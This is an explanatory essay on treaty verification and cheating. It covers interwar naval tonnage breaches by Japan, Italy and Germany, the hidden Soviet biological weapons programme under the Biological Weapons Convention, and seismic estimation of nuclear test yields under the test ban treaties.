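Published figures for *Mogami*'s displacement differ, partly because Japan rebuilt the ship soon after completing it. Some reference works repeat the official 8,500 tons. According to Navypedia, the design had reached 9,500 tons by 1931, when construction began, and the 1936 redesign raised the standard displacement to 11,200 tons. The last two ships of the class entered service at that weight in October 1937, when Japan was no longer bound by any limit. The breach was therefore the false declaration and the first two ships, which joined the fleet in 1935. Other estimates put those two at about 11,000 tons as completed.

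Understating the weight of each ship also helped Japan under the limit on total tonnage. After counting its existing ships, Japan had 50,955 tons left for light cruisers, which it planned to use for four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. Counted at 11,200 tons each, the first four would have used 44,800 tons, leaving too little for even one of the other two.

Germany began building *Bismarck* in 1936 and promised Britain again in 1937 to respect the 35,000-ton limit. It denounced the naval agreement in April 1939, more than a year before the ship entered service, so the breach was starting a ship over the limit while declaring a smaller tonnage.

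Comparing the Italian *Gorizia* with the American *Pensacola* suggests what the extra weight made possible. The ships were about equally fast, and *Pensacola* carried ten 8-inch guns to *Gorizia*'s eight, but *Gorizia*'s side armour was 150 mm thick, against 64 to 102 mm on *Pensacola*. *Gorizia* weighed about 2,600 tons more. *Pensacola* was some 900 tons under the treaty limit, so cheating accounts for only about two-thirds of the difference.

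### What overloading cost Japan

Japan's naval staff asked for more than its designers could fit into a legal ship. For *Mogami* it wanted fifteen guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots (69 km/h), and armour around the ammunition that could stop 8-inch shells. Designers had struggled to meet less demanding requirements on 10,000 tons. They welded much of the hull instead of riveting it to save weight, but the ship still exceeded its declared tonnage.

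The first disaster came in March 1934, when *Tomozuru*, one of the torpedo boats built to fit the 600-ton exemption, capsized in heavy seas because it carried too much weight too high up. Most of the crew died. The navy then checked the stability of its other new ships. On the four *Mogami*-class cruisers, the builders lowered the superstructure and abandoned a planned aircraft hangar. On the two least complete, they also reduced the height between decks and cut the boilers from ten to eight. The navy also had to rebuild a new class of destroyers, on which designers had tried to fit nearly the armament of a larger type.

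Besides its poor stability, *Mogami* had a weak hull that bent out of shape during trials even in slightly rough water. Workers repaired it. In September 1935, however, a typhoon hit part of the fleet during exercises, tore the bows off two destroyers and badly damaged the hulls of *Mogami* and its sister *Mikuma*. The navy stopped work on the two unfinished cruisers of the class while engineers studied the damage.

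The engineers replaced most of the welds in heavily stressed places with rivets, strengthened the hull lengthwise and added large bulges to the sides to make the ships more stable. These changes raised the standard displacement to 11,200 tons and slowed the ships by two knots. *Mikuma* was in the shipyard until October 1937 and *Mogami* until February 1938, so Japan could not use any of the four ships for most of 1937.

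Both cheating and the constraints of the treaty contributed to these problems. *Tomozuru* was an attempt to fit a large armament into a class that the treaty exempted. *Mogami*'s hull was weak because the designers had tried to stay near 8,500 tons, and the ship became sound only after they abandoned that target. If Japan had been willing to ignore the limit completely, it could have built a strong 11,000-ton cruiser from the start.

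### Counting ships and weighing them

An attaché could count the ships in a harbour and often estimate their length and width. To estimate a ship's weight, he also had to know its draught and how much fuel was on board. By a rough calculation, a cruiser of *Mogami*'s length and width sinks about one foot deeper for every 750 tons added. A full load of oil, which the treaty did not count, weighed about 2,200 tons and would lower the ship by about three feet. The 2,700 tons by which the redesigned class exceeded its declared weight would lower it by about three and a half feet. From the quay, an overweight cruiser with empty tanks would therefore have looked much like one that matched its declared weight and had full tanks.

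American intelligence was still unsure of the ships' displacement in 1942. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet for the US Navy, listed them at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 "estimated". The true standard displacement was by then around 12,000 tons, because the 8-inch guns had added more weight. The Americans had realised that the official figure was false, but if their own estimate referred to standard displacement, it was well over a thousand tons too high.

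An accident once gave Britain a much better opportunity to check a cruiser's displacement, close to an on-site inspection. In August 1936 a fuel tank for *Gorizia*'s aircraft exploded off Tangier, and the damaged cruiser went into dry dock at the British base at Gibraltar. In dry dock, engineers can measure a ship's underwater hull and work out its displacement at any draught. British officials examined the ship and correctly concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons.

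Britain made no formal complaint. The treaty provided no body to hear one, and its limits would expire in about four months. By tradition, a proven breach would also have freed the other parties from their obligations, but Britain wanted to preserve naval limits and still hoped that Italy would join the new treaty. These facts could explain Britain's silence, but they do not establish why officials chose it.

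Without complaints, the official figures were accepted for a long time. In 1968 the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation still concluded that the parties appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, including the Anglo-German agreement, although it knew that prosecutors at Nuremberg had accused Germany of building oversized capital ships. The weights in later ship histories contradict that conclusion. The same study found more violations of treaties with elaborate inspections than of those that relied on good faith, and attributed the difference to whether the victors had imposed a treaty or the parties had negotiated it. That may be partly right, but violations of the naval treaties were also easier to miss because nobody checked the ships' weights.

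### The escalator clause and the telegram of 1938

The parties worried most about rivals outside the treaties. In 1930 France and Italy had not accepted limits on their smaller warships, and Britain feared that it would have to match them. The negotiators therefore added an escalator clause. A party could exceed its limits if it thought an outsider's building programme threatened its security, even if that programme was legal. It first had to tell its partners how much tonnage it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

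The 1936 treaty contained several clauses that let its signatories exceed its limits. Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above those limits. By early 1938 Japan was rumoured to be building enormous battleships, and in February the three signatories asked it to confirm that it was keeping to 35,000 tons. Japan refused to give any information.

The Americans wanted to use the escalator clause but could not show that its condition had been met. In instructions sent to the American embassy in London on 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938), Secretary of State Cordell Hull conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, which he saw as a serious objection to relying on Article 25. He argued instead that Japan's refusal to supply information affected American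 security. He also wanted no new upper limit on the size of battleships or their guns. President Roosevelt approved the telegram with a note in the margin.

At the end of March the three governments invoked the clause, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Their suspicion was correct, as *Yamato* had been under construction since November. But they had inferred this from Japan's silence. Japan had no duty to answer them, and a country with nothing to hide might also have refused, out of pride or to keep its rivals guessing. If they had been wrong, they would have abandoned the old limit unnecessarily. The new limit was still far too low to match *Yamato*, whose real size they did not know.

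### Whether the treaties hurt the countries that kept them

Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties had been a disaster. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of his view, they left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and Americans died retaking them. He believed the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed. The breaches seem to strengthen his case, since American designers left tonnage unused while Japanese and Italian designers exceeded their limits.

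Naval Gazing accepts that cheating was widespread but argues that the treaties kept the breaches small. A "10,000-ton" cruiser that actually weighed 12,000 tons gave a navy a real advantage, but a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns would have been worse for its opponents. A navy that wanted to hide its cheating had to build ships that could pass as legal. The known breaches under the treaties ranged from about a sixth to a third of the declared weight, whereas *Yamato*, the first battleship Japan designed for the period after the treaties, exceeded the old limit by more than 70%. This gives the argument some support, but the comparison is imperfect because Japan's ambitions and budget had also grown by 1937.

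Morison's argument also assumes that the United States would have built more ships without the treaties. For most of the period, the country did not build up to its limits. Tight budgets and public support for disarmament kept the fleet below them until Roosevelt took office in 1933. The next year, Congress approved more than a hundred ships to be built over eight years. American admirals could then present the limits to Congress as a target. The case is different for Britain, which in the 1920s started almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined and had wanted many more cruisers than the 1930 treaty allowed.

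The argument about tonnage does not rebut one part of Morison's charge, the ban on new fortifications. The ban was a real military sacrifice, and unlike a few hundred tons of armour, it affected where the United States could fight. But it lapsed with the Washington Treaty at the end of 1936, and the country was slow to take advantage. In February 1939 the House of Representatives voted down money to improve the harbour at Guam.

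## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspections

Like the naval treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, but biological weapons are much easier to hide than cruisers. The Soviet Union violated the convention from the day it took effect in 1975 until at least 1992 by running the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

### What the negotiators removed

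Diplomats negotiated about biological and chemical weapons together until July 1969, when Britain, which had already given up its own germ weapons, proposed a separate treaty on them. That November President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty at first but changed its position in 1971.

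The two superpowers then settled the final text between them. As Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), they removed the British draft's ban on research and its arrangements for on-site verification. The British had proposed investigations only after a complaint, not routine visits to laboratories. Under the final text, a state that suspects a breach may consult the other party or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

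Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes and toxins unless the kind and amount suit a peaceful purpose, such as protection against disease. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them in war. Article II requires members to destroy whatever they already have or divert it to peaceful uses. The convention had 189 members by May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025).

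Because the treaty's rule depends on purpose, it covers even pathogens nobody had thought of in 1972. But the treaty does not ban research, so scientists could study how to make a microbe more dangerous and say they were not yet developing a weapon. The Soviet programme went further and built and stored weapons, which breached the treaty under any interpretation.

### The decision to expand

At the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were accepting the treaty text, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme, which had existed since 1928. The committee planned to apply the new techniques of molecular genetics to weapons.

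Accounts differ on when Biopreparat, the organisation that did much of the new work, was founded. Chas Bartolome's *Biopreparat* (2022) dates the founding to 1971, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* places it after a secret decree that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev issued in 1973. The party may have approved the expansion first and given the detailed orders later. On either date, the leadership planned the breach before the convention took effect. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

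### Biopreparat and its cover

Officially, Biopreparat belonged to a civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. It did real pharmaceutical research, and some of its roughly 38 facilities in 1990 did no weapons work. Its civilian identity let its scientists deal with Western colleagues without arousing much suspicion.

The Ministry of Defence was nevertheless its only customer for weapons work and supplied many of its staff. The ministry kept the stockpiles and the main peacetime factories at its own sites. At least seven or eight other plants stood ready to start mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war. These plants looked like ordinary industrial buildings and might contain nothing forbidden until the order came.

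The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, puts the programme's staff at about 65,000 at its height. Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000 of them, including some 9,000 key scientists and engineers. The military institutes employed about 15,000, and another 10,000 at the Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against crops and livestock. These figures are hard to check because Russia has closed the archives and made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. Historians therefore depend heavily on defectors and interviews with former participants. The totals also include many people who did civilian work or did not officially know what their institute was for.

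Biopreparat's institutes used layers of cover stories. They told most employees and the local population that they did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of their work. They told staff with a higher clearance that they were developing defences against germ weapons. Only a small group with a special clearance officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a large virus research centre in Siberia, this group was 30 of the 4,200 staff. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, doubted that the cover stories fooled anyone for long, because he thought even a beginner could see the purpose of the work.

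Scientists at the military institutes knew about the convention, but their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones.

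Secrecy extended to the top of the government. By 1990 apparently only four leaders knew everything about the programme: Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and Lev Zaikov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, though officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, probably did too. Even so, Zaikov described the programme to Gorbachev that May in a memorandum that contained some false information. Leitenberg concludes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet diplomats had to deny the programme abroad while depending on the military for their facts.

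### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. At least 77 fell ill and between 66 and 68 died. The city had a military microbiology institute, Compound 19, which American and British intelligence had identified as one of several possible weapons sites. Soviet authorities said people had caught the disease by eating contaminated meat or handling diseased animals.

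Autopsies could have quickly shown which explanation was right, because anthrax from meat or animals infects the gut or the skin, while airborne spores infect the lungs. But the KGB confiscated the hospital records. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980 and protested several more times over the following years. Soviet officials replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente.

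Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons since the 1960s, found the tainted-meat story plausible, as did some of the other American experts who heard Soviet doctors present their case in 1988. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region. The US government had also damaged its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in South-East Asia. Meselson and others traced the yellow spots that officials had offered as evidence to bee droppings, which gave scientists reason to be wary of other American accusations.

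A leak from a military laboratory would not have proved a breach of the convention, because a state may keep anthrax for vaccine tests and analysts disagreed about how much had escaped.

In 1992 Russia let a Western team led by Meselson into the city. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team interviewed survivors and relatives to work out where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from Compound 19, and sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have caused illness along the path of the wind. Meselson had once thought the Soviet account plausible, and he helped disprove it only after he gained access to the site, 13 years after the outbreak.

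### The first defector

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His account showed the American and British governments that they had greatly underestimated the programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes their intelligence from the 1970s as meagre and often of doubtful value, and that from the 1980s as only a little better. Intelligence agencies had correctly identified several sites, but Pasechnik could explain what people did inside one of them.

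| Event | Date | Years after signing | Years after the convention took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 7 | 4 |
| First American compliance report to address the breach | January 1984 | Almost 12 | Almost 9 |
| Pasechnik's defection | October 1989 | 17½ | 14½ |
| Yeltsin's admission | Early 1992 | About 20 | About 17 |

The Soviet breach began in March 1975, when the convention took effect, and other governments had no firm knowledge of it for about fourteen and a half years. The United States had correctly accused the Soviet Union before then but could not prove it.

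On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain privately asked Moscow to end the programme. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission drafted a denial. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), took it to the foreign ministry, where Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, told him that he knew none of it was true.

Over the next 14 months, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their ministers and ambassadors raised the matter as many as 15 times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that an offensive programme existed. Leitenberg, who has studied Politburo papers, is certain that Gorbachev knew about it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says he tried to shut the programme down but could not control the men who ran it. Both accounts could be true, since Gorbachev was also losing control of Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics and the economy.

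### Visits, an admission and a failed agreement

The governments agreed to visit each other's sites. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes, including Pasechnik's. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described how officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine and passed off weapons-testing chambers as agricultural equipment. At Vector, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, although Soviet officials had admitted nothing. In December Soviet experts visited American sites and afterwards accused the United States of continuing its own offensive work.

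The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the programme in early 1992, and on 11 April he issued a decree to end it. He promised to dismiss the officers in charge but never did. He even chose one of the generals to lead the commission that was to oversee disarmament.

Alibek defected to the United States that autumn. He had seen far more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik and supplied much of what outsiders now know about it. He reported that parts of the programme were still running under Yeltsin. Another scientist from Pasechnik's old institute had also defected, and in September the United States and Britain pressed Russia into signing a joint statement. Under it, the three countries would visit one another's civilian biological sites, and Russia promised access to its military ones.

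The civilian visits continued until 1994 and reinforced Western suspicions, but the military visits never took place. Russian negotiators insisted on first agreeing on definitions and detailed rules, arguing that the lack of them had led to false accusations in 1991. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas, which was hard to refuse on grounds of reciprocity. By 1996 the talks had failed, and Yeltsin had lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

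Western funding achieved more than the joint statement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture plants to civilian work, which gave them regular access to the plants and good evidence that the work there was peaceful. But the Defence Ministry's three main laboratories stayed closed to them.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The lack of inspections made the breach possible, but most other members could have cheated too and apparently did not. Soviet leaders must also have wanted the weapons, or at least seen no reason to stop the people who did.

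Soviet officials told their scientists that the United States had never given up germ weapons, a belief that American agencies had encouraged. In the 1960s the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent reported that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

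In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the operation might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, but two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to cheat. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed supported the idea that it had, and the Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention the operation. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. A better reason to doubt the operation's influence is that the Soviet programme continued for two decades even though Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating. The accusation was probably more useful for motivating scientists than for deciding policy.

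Institutional interests explain more. The proposal to modernise came from leading scientists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, had held the field back for decades, and molecular biologists were competing for scarce money. A weapons programme could pay for their research. The Defence Ministry was apparently less enthusiastic and kept using older methods in some of its work. But by then the programme had its own laboratories, test site and career officers. Chas Bartolome notes that it lasted about 65 years, compared with 27 for the American one.

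Nobody has established what the Soviet biological weapons were for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, citing Alibek among others, describes a doctrine of attacking American cities with germ and nuclear weapons together. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile, and the aircraft that carried the weapons could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. He infers that the targets were in Europe or China. If he is right, the Soviet Union spent two decades on a huge arsenal that it could not deliver against its main opponent.

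Soviet leaders also had little to fear from discovery. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies because its opponent rewards its restraint and would withdraw the reward after a breach. But the United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty existed, without asking for anything in return, and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, so it was unlikely to resume production in response to Soviet cheating. The joint gain from the agreement (S in the model) was therefore close to zero, and in that case even certain detection does not deter cheating. The Soviet Union did risk its trade with the West and its nuclear negotiations, which may be why it worked so hard to keep the programme secret. Yet when the United States and Britain had firm evidence, they kept their protest private, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev.

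### Whether inspections would have found the programme

Soviet leaders expected inspectors to find at least the stockpiles. By November 1986 negotiations on a chemical weapons ban had made foreign visits to Soviet plants likely, and the Politburo was planning to destroy its germ weapons and the equipment for filling them within about 18 months. The prospect of inspections had led it to a decision it had not made in the convention's first eleven years. It meant to keep the advanced research, presumably because it thought visitors could not identify it. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat won repeated delays, so destruction apparently did not start until late 1989.

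The visits of 1991 support that judgement. The visitors knew from Pasechnik where to look and what to ask, but they still came away with strong suspicions and no admission. Without a defector, they might have taken the same institutes for a wasteful pharmaceutical industry. UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers after 1991 and still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made germ weapons.

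Much would have depended on where inspectors could go. The stockpiles, the main factories and the open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea all belonged to the Defence Ministry. Inspectors with access to them would probably have found proof within a few visits, or forced the Soviet Union to move or abandon the weapons. Inspectors limited to declared civilian sites would have had to interpret ambiguous research and half-used plants. In 1972 neither superpower would have opened its military bases, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe, so the British draft could hardly have led to inspections of the Defence Ministry's sites.

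Even weak inspections would have made the breach harder to hide. Biopreparat would have needed convincing civilian work at every site, and more of its staff would have had to lie to foreigners, which the technicians at Vector failed to do. Each refusal of access would also have given other governments something definite to complain about, whereas before 1989 they had only satellite photographs, rumours and an outbreak with an innocent explanation.

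### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the convention's members tried to add the missing verification. Experts started studying possible measures in 1992, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, let international staff visit some of them, and allowed short-notice investigations when a state suspected a breach.

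The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. That December they also proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Leitenberg blames the United States for destroying the chance of verification, but the visits of 1991 to 1994 gave some support to the first American argument, because hosts had lied and nobody could compel them to stop. But those visits had also strengthened the case against Russia, and the protocol would have made such access routine.

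The worry about biodefence was sincere. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly copied a Soviet germ bomb and built a small production plant from commercial equipment to study the threat. Officials considered this defensive and therefore legal. A foreign inspector might have disagreed, and the United States would have looked guilty despite complying with the treaty.

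Since 1987 members have instead exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and past programmes. Nobody checks them, and many states do not submit any.

### Russia today and the American proposal to use AI

The U.S. State Department (2025) assessed in its April compliance report that Russia still has an offensive programme, having absorbed the Soviet one instead of dismantling it. In its declarations of biodefence work, Russia has consistently reported nothing new and has never mentioned the Defence Ministry's sites. The department also pointed to expensive renovations at the ministry's virus institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. It recorded no discussions with Russia about the matter in 2024, although Washington imposed new sanctions that May.

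The published evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A government might renovate a virus institute for defensive research, and secrecy about a military laboratory does not show what happens in it. The United States may have stronger evidence that it has not published. According to the same report's entry on Iran, the United States finds it difficult to tell some permitted research from prohibited work.

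Russia rejects the accusations. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissing an earlier American report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence. By 2012 Russia had also abandoned Yeltsin's admission, and its official position was that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme.

A death in Siberia in 2026 shows how little other governments can find out. Russia told the United States very little about the death, that of a worker from a plague research centre, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) reports that the department sent Moscow a formal request for more information in October. Washington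 based its complaint on Russia's international health obligations, not on the convention.

In a speech to the United Nations in September 2025, President Trump called for an end to the development of biological weapons and promised an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. Six months later, the State Department was still working to create the system. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that he wanted it "in the very near term", but he did not describe how it would work. Software could help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and it might identify sites worth examining. It could not show what happens inside the Defence Ministry's laboratories, and no government is obliged to allow visits to sites that the software flags.

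A working group of the convention's members is considering seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had only five negotiating days left after its August session, and that members still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The final session opened in Geneva in December 2026. António Guterres urged the delegates in a video address to strengthen controls and warned that AI could make biological weapons far more dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

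## Nuclear test bans and the problem of measuring an explosion

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion is harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because even deep underground it shakes the earth thousands of kilometres away. But seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, the Soviet Union would accept three, and they never agreed on a number. Daley notes that they also disagreed about how an inspection should work. The talks on a full ban failed.

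### The treaty of 1963 and the move underground

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, the only kind that seemed to need inspections. Each country could monitor the banned kinds without entering another's territory. An explosion in the air, for example, leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders.

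The partial ban still served the superpowers' interests, because a signatory without nuclear weapons would find it much harder to develop them if it could not test in the atmosphere. Cameron describes how both Moscow and Washington wanted West Germany to remain non-nuclear, and they could keep testing underground without undermining this aim. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

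Both superpowers already knew how to test underground. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) dates the first contained American underground nuclear explosion to September 1957, in Nevada, and the first Soviet underground test to October 1961, in Kazakhstan. After 1963 the two countries exploded more than a thousand further devices in shafts and tunnels, and the development of new warheads hardly slowed. Most of the fallout stopped, although accidents still happened. In December 1970 a 10-kiloton test in Nevada, called Baneberry, threw radioactive dust into the air.

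### From magnitude to yield

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they would observe the cap from 1976, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Under the 1963 treaty, a government only had to detect forbidden explosions. Now it also had to estimate how powerful an explosion was, using instruments outside the country where it took place.

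Seismologists begin with P waves, the compression waves that travel through the earth and reach a distant station first. They take the logarithm of the wave's size, correct it for distance and average the results from many stations. This gives the explosion's magnitude, m. One more unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion. Explosions of known power show that magnitude rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the yield, Y, which is the energy released in kilotons:

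m = a + b log Y

The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, and b is the amount by which magnitude grows when the yield increases tenfold. To estimate an unknown yield, an analyst turns the formula round:

Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

Both constants depend on the rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, explain that Nevada lies in a geologically active region, where hot rock in the top 200 kilometres of the earth absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies in a stable region where P waves lose much less energy. An explosion there therefore has a larger magnitude than an equally powerful one in Nevada. Khalturin and colleagues give a and b as 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk and 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada.

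Suppose the Soviet Union carried out a lawful test of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to this magnitude would subtract 3.92 and divide by 0.81, which gives 2.67. Ten to the power of 2.67 is about 470, so a legal test would appear to have a yield of about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit.

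The difference between the two regions caused mistrust before anyone understood it. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of ordinary explosives underground in Kyrgyzstan, and its negotiators reported that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American expert on test detection, rejected this because the negotiators had given no details. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet statement understandable now that the regional difference is known.

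Even with the right constants, a single reading is uncertain. For a test at Semipalatinsk, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, and an error of 0.23 doubles or halves it.

### The accusation of Soviet cheating

By the early 1970s, American scientists had shown in studies within the Defense Department that Soviet tests produced larger magnitudes. The government rejected their conclusion until 1977, when it began to correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from each Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada constants. According to Evernden and Marsh, the evidence already supported a correction of at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk, but officials chose 0.2 and never said why. The size of the correction largely determines whether the lawful test in the example looks legal.

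| Amount subtracted from the Soviet magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 (US government figure from 1977) | 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

The Soviet Union stopped its very large tests in 1976, as the treaty required, but the magnitudes of its biggest remaining tests rose from 5.8 to 6.2 over the following years. With the small correction the United States applied, a magnitude of 6.2 implied a yield of about 370 kilotons. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

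Evernden and Marsh used surface waves to check the correction. These waves travel along the earth's surface, and the hot rock under Nevada barely affects them. For 33 Soviet tests, the yields calculated from P waves with the Nevada constants were three to four times as large as those from surface waves. A correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, and 0.35 for the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, made the two sets of yields agree. The travel times of P waves also pointed to 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

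Even after this correction, the five largest tests had estimated yields of about 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought the true correction might be slightly larger, the rock might have affected the readings, or these tests might have slightly exceeded the limit. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the negotiators of 1974 had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

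Evernden had helped to discover the difference between the sites, so he had a stake in the argument. But the surface waves and the travel times are separate lines of evidence, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had reached a similar view of the Soviet tests. The evidence does not rule out small breaches, but it gives little support to the charge that the Soviet Union was testing far above the limit.

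Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. Under the treaty's protocol, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of past tests only when they ratified it, so the United States was delaying ratification over an uncertainty that ratification would have reduced.

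If the charge was a false alarm of the kind Coe and Vaynman warn about, the punishment was mild. Washington publicly accused Moscow, but both governments continued to observe the 150-kiloton cap.

### Measuring a test from close by

American scientists could have resolved much of the dispute by recording explosions near the Soviet site. Private researchers were the first to work there. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, paid for a team from the University of California to work near Semipalatinsk. In September 1987 Soviet and American scientists set off three chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons in Kazakhstan and recorded the signals.

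In 1988 the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada in August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. Each team placed a cable in a hole close to the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion is. The result doesn't depend on the rock between the test site and a distant seismometer.

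Both teams also recorded seismic waves, so they could compare the two methods on the same explosion. One test is not enough to determine both constants in the formula, but it can show that a correction is wrong. Estimates from distant P waves put the Soviet test at roughly 110 kilotons. With the correction of 0.2, an explosion of that size would have appeared to be about 200 kilotons.

The experiment also showed that each side could let foreigners work beside a nuclear test without giving up the secrets of its warheads. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol, which allowed seismic stations on each other's territory and on-site measurement of larger tests. The treaty took effect in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

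### The comprehensive ban and its monitoring network

Negotiations on a complete test ban opened in Geneva in 1994. Diplomats could draw on technical work dating from 1976, when the disarmament conference there set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, who came from both sides of the Cold War, designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data and tested it in three large trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Daley takes the group as evidence that joint technical tests can come before a political agreement, but notes that the group's work needed two decades and an existing arms control framework. Cooperation was probably also easier because the work did not commit the members' governments to a ban.

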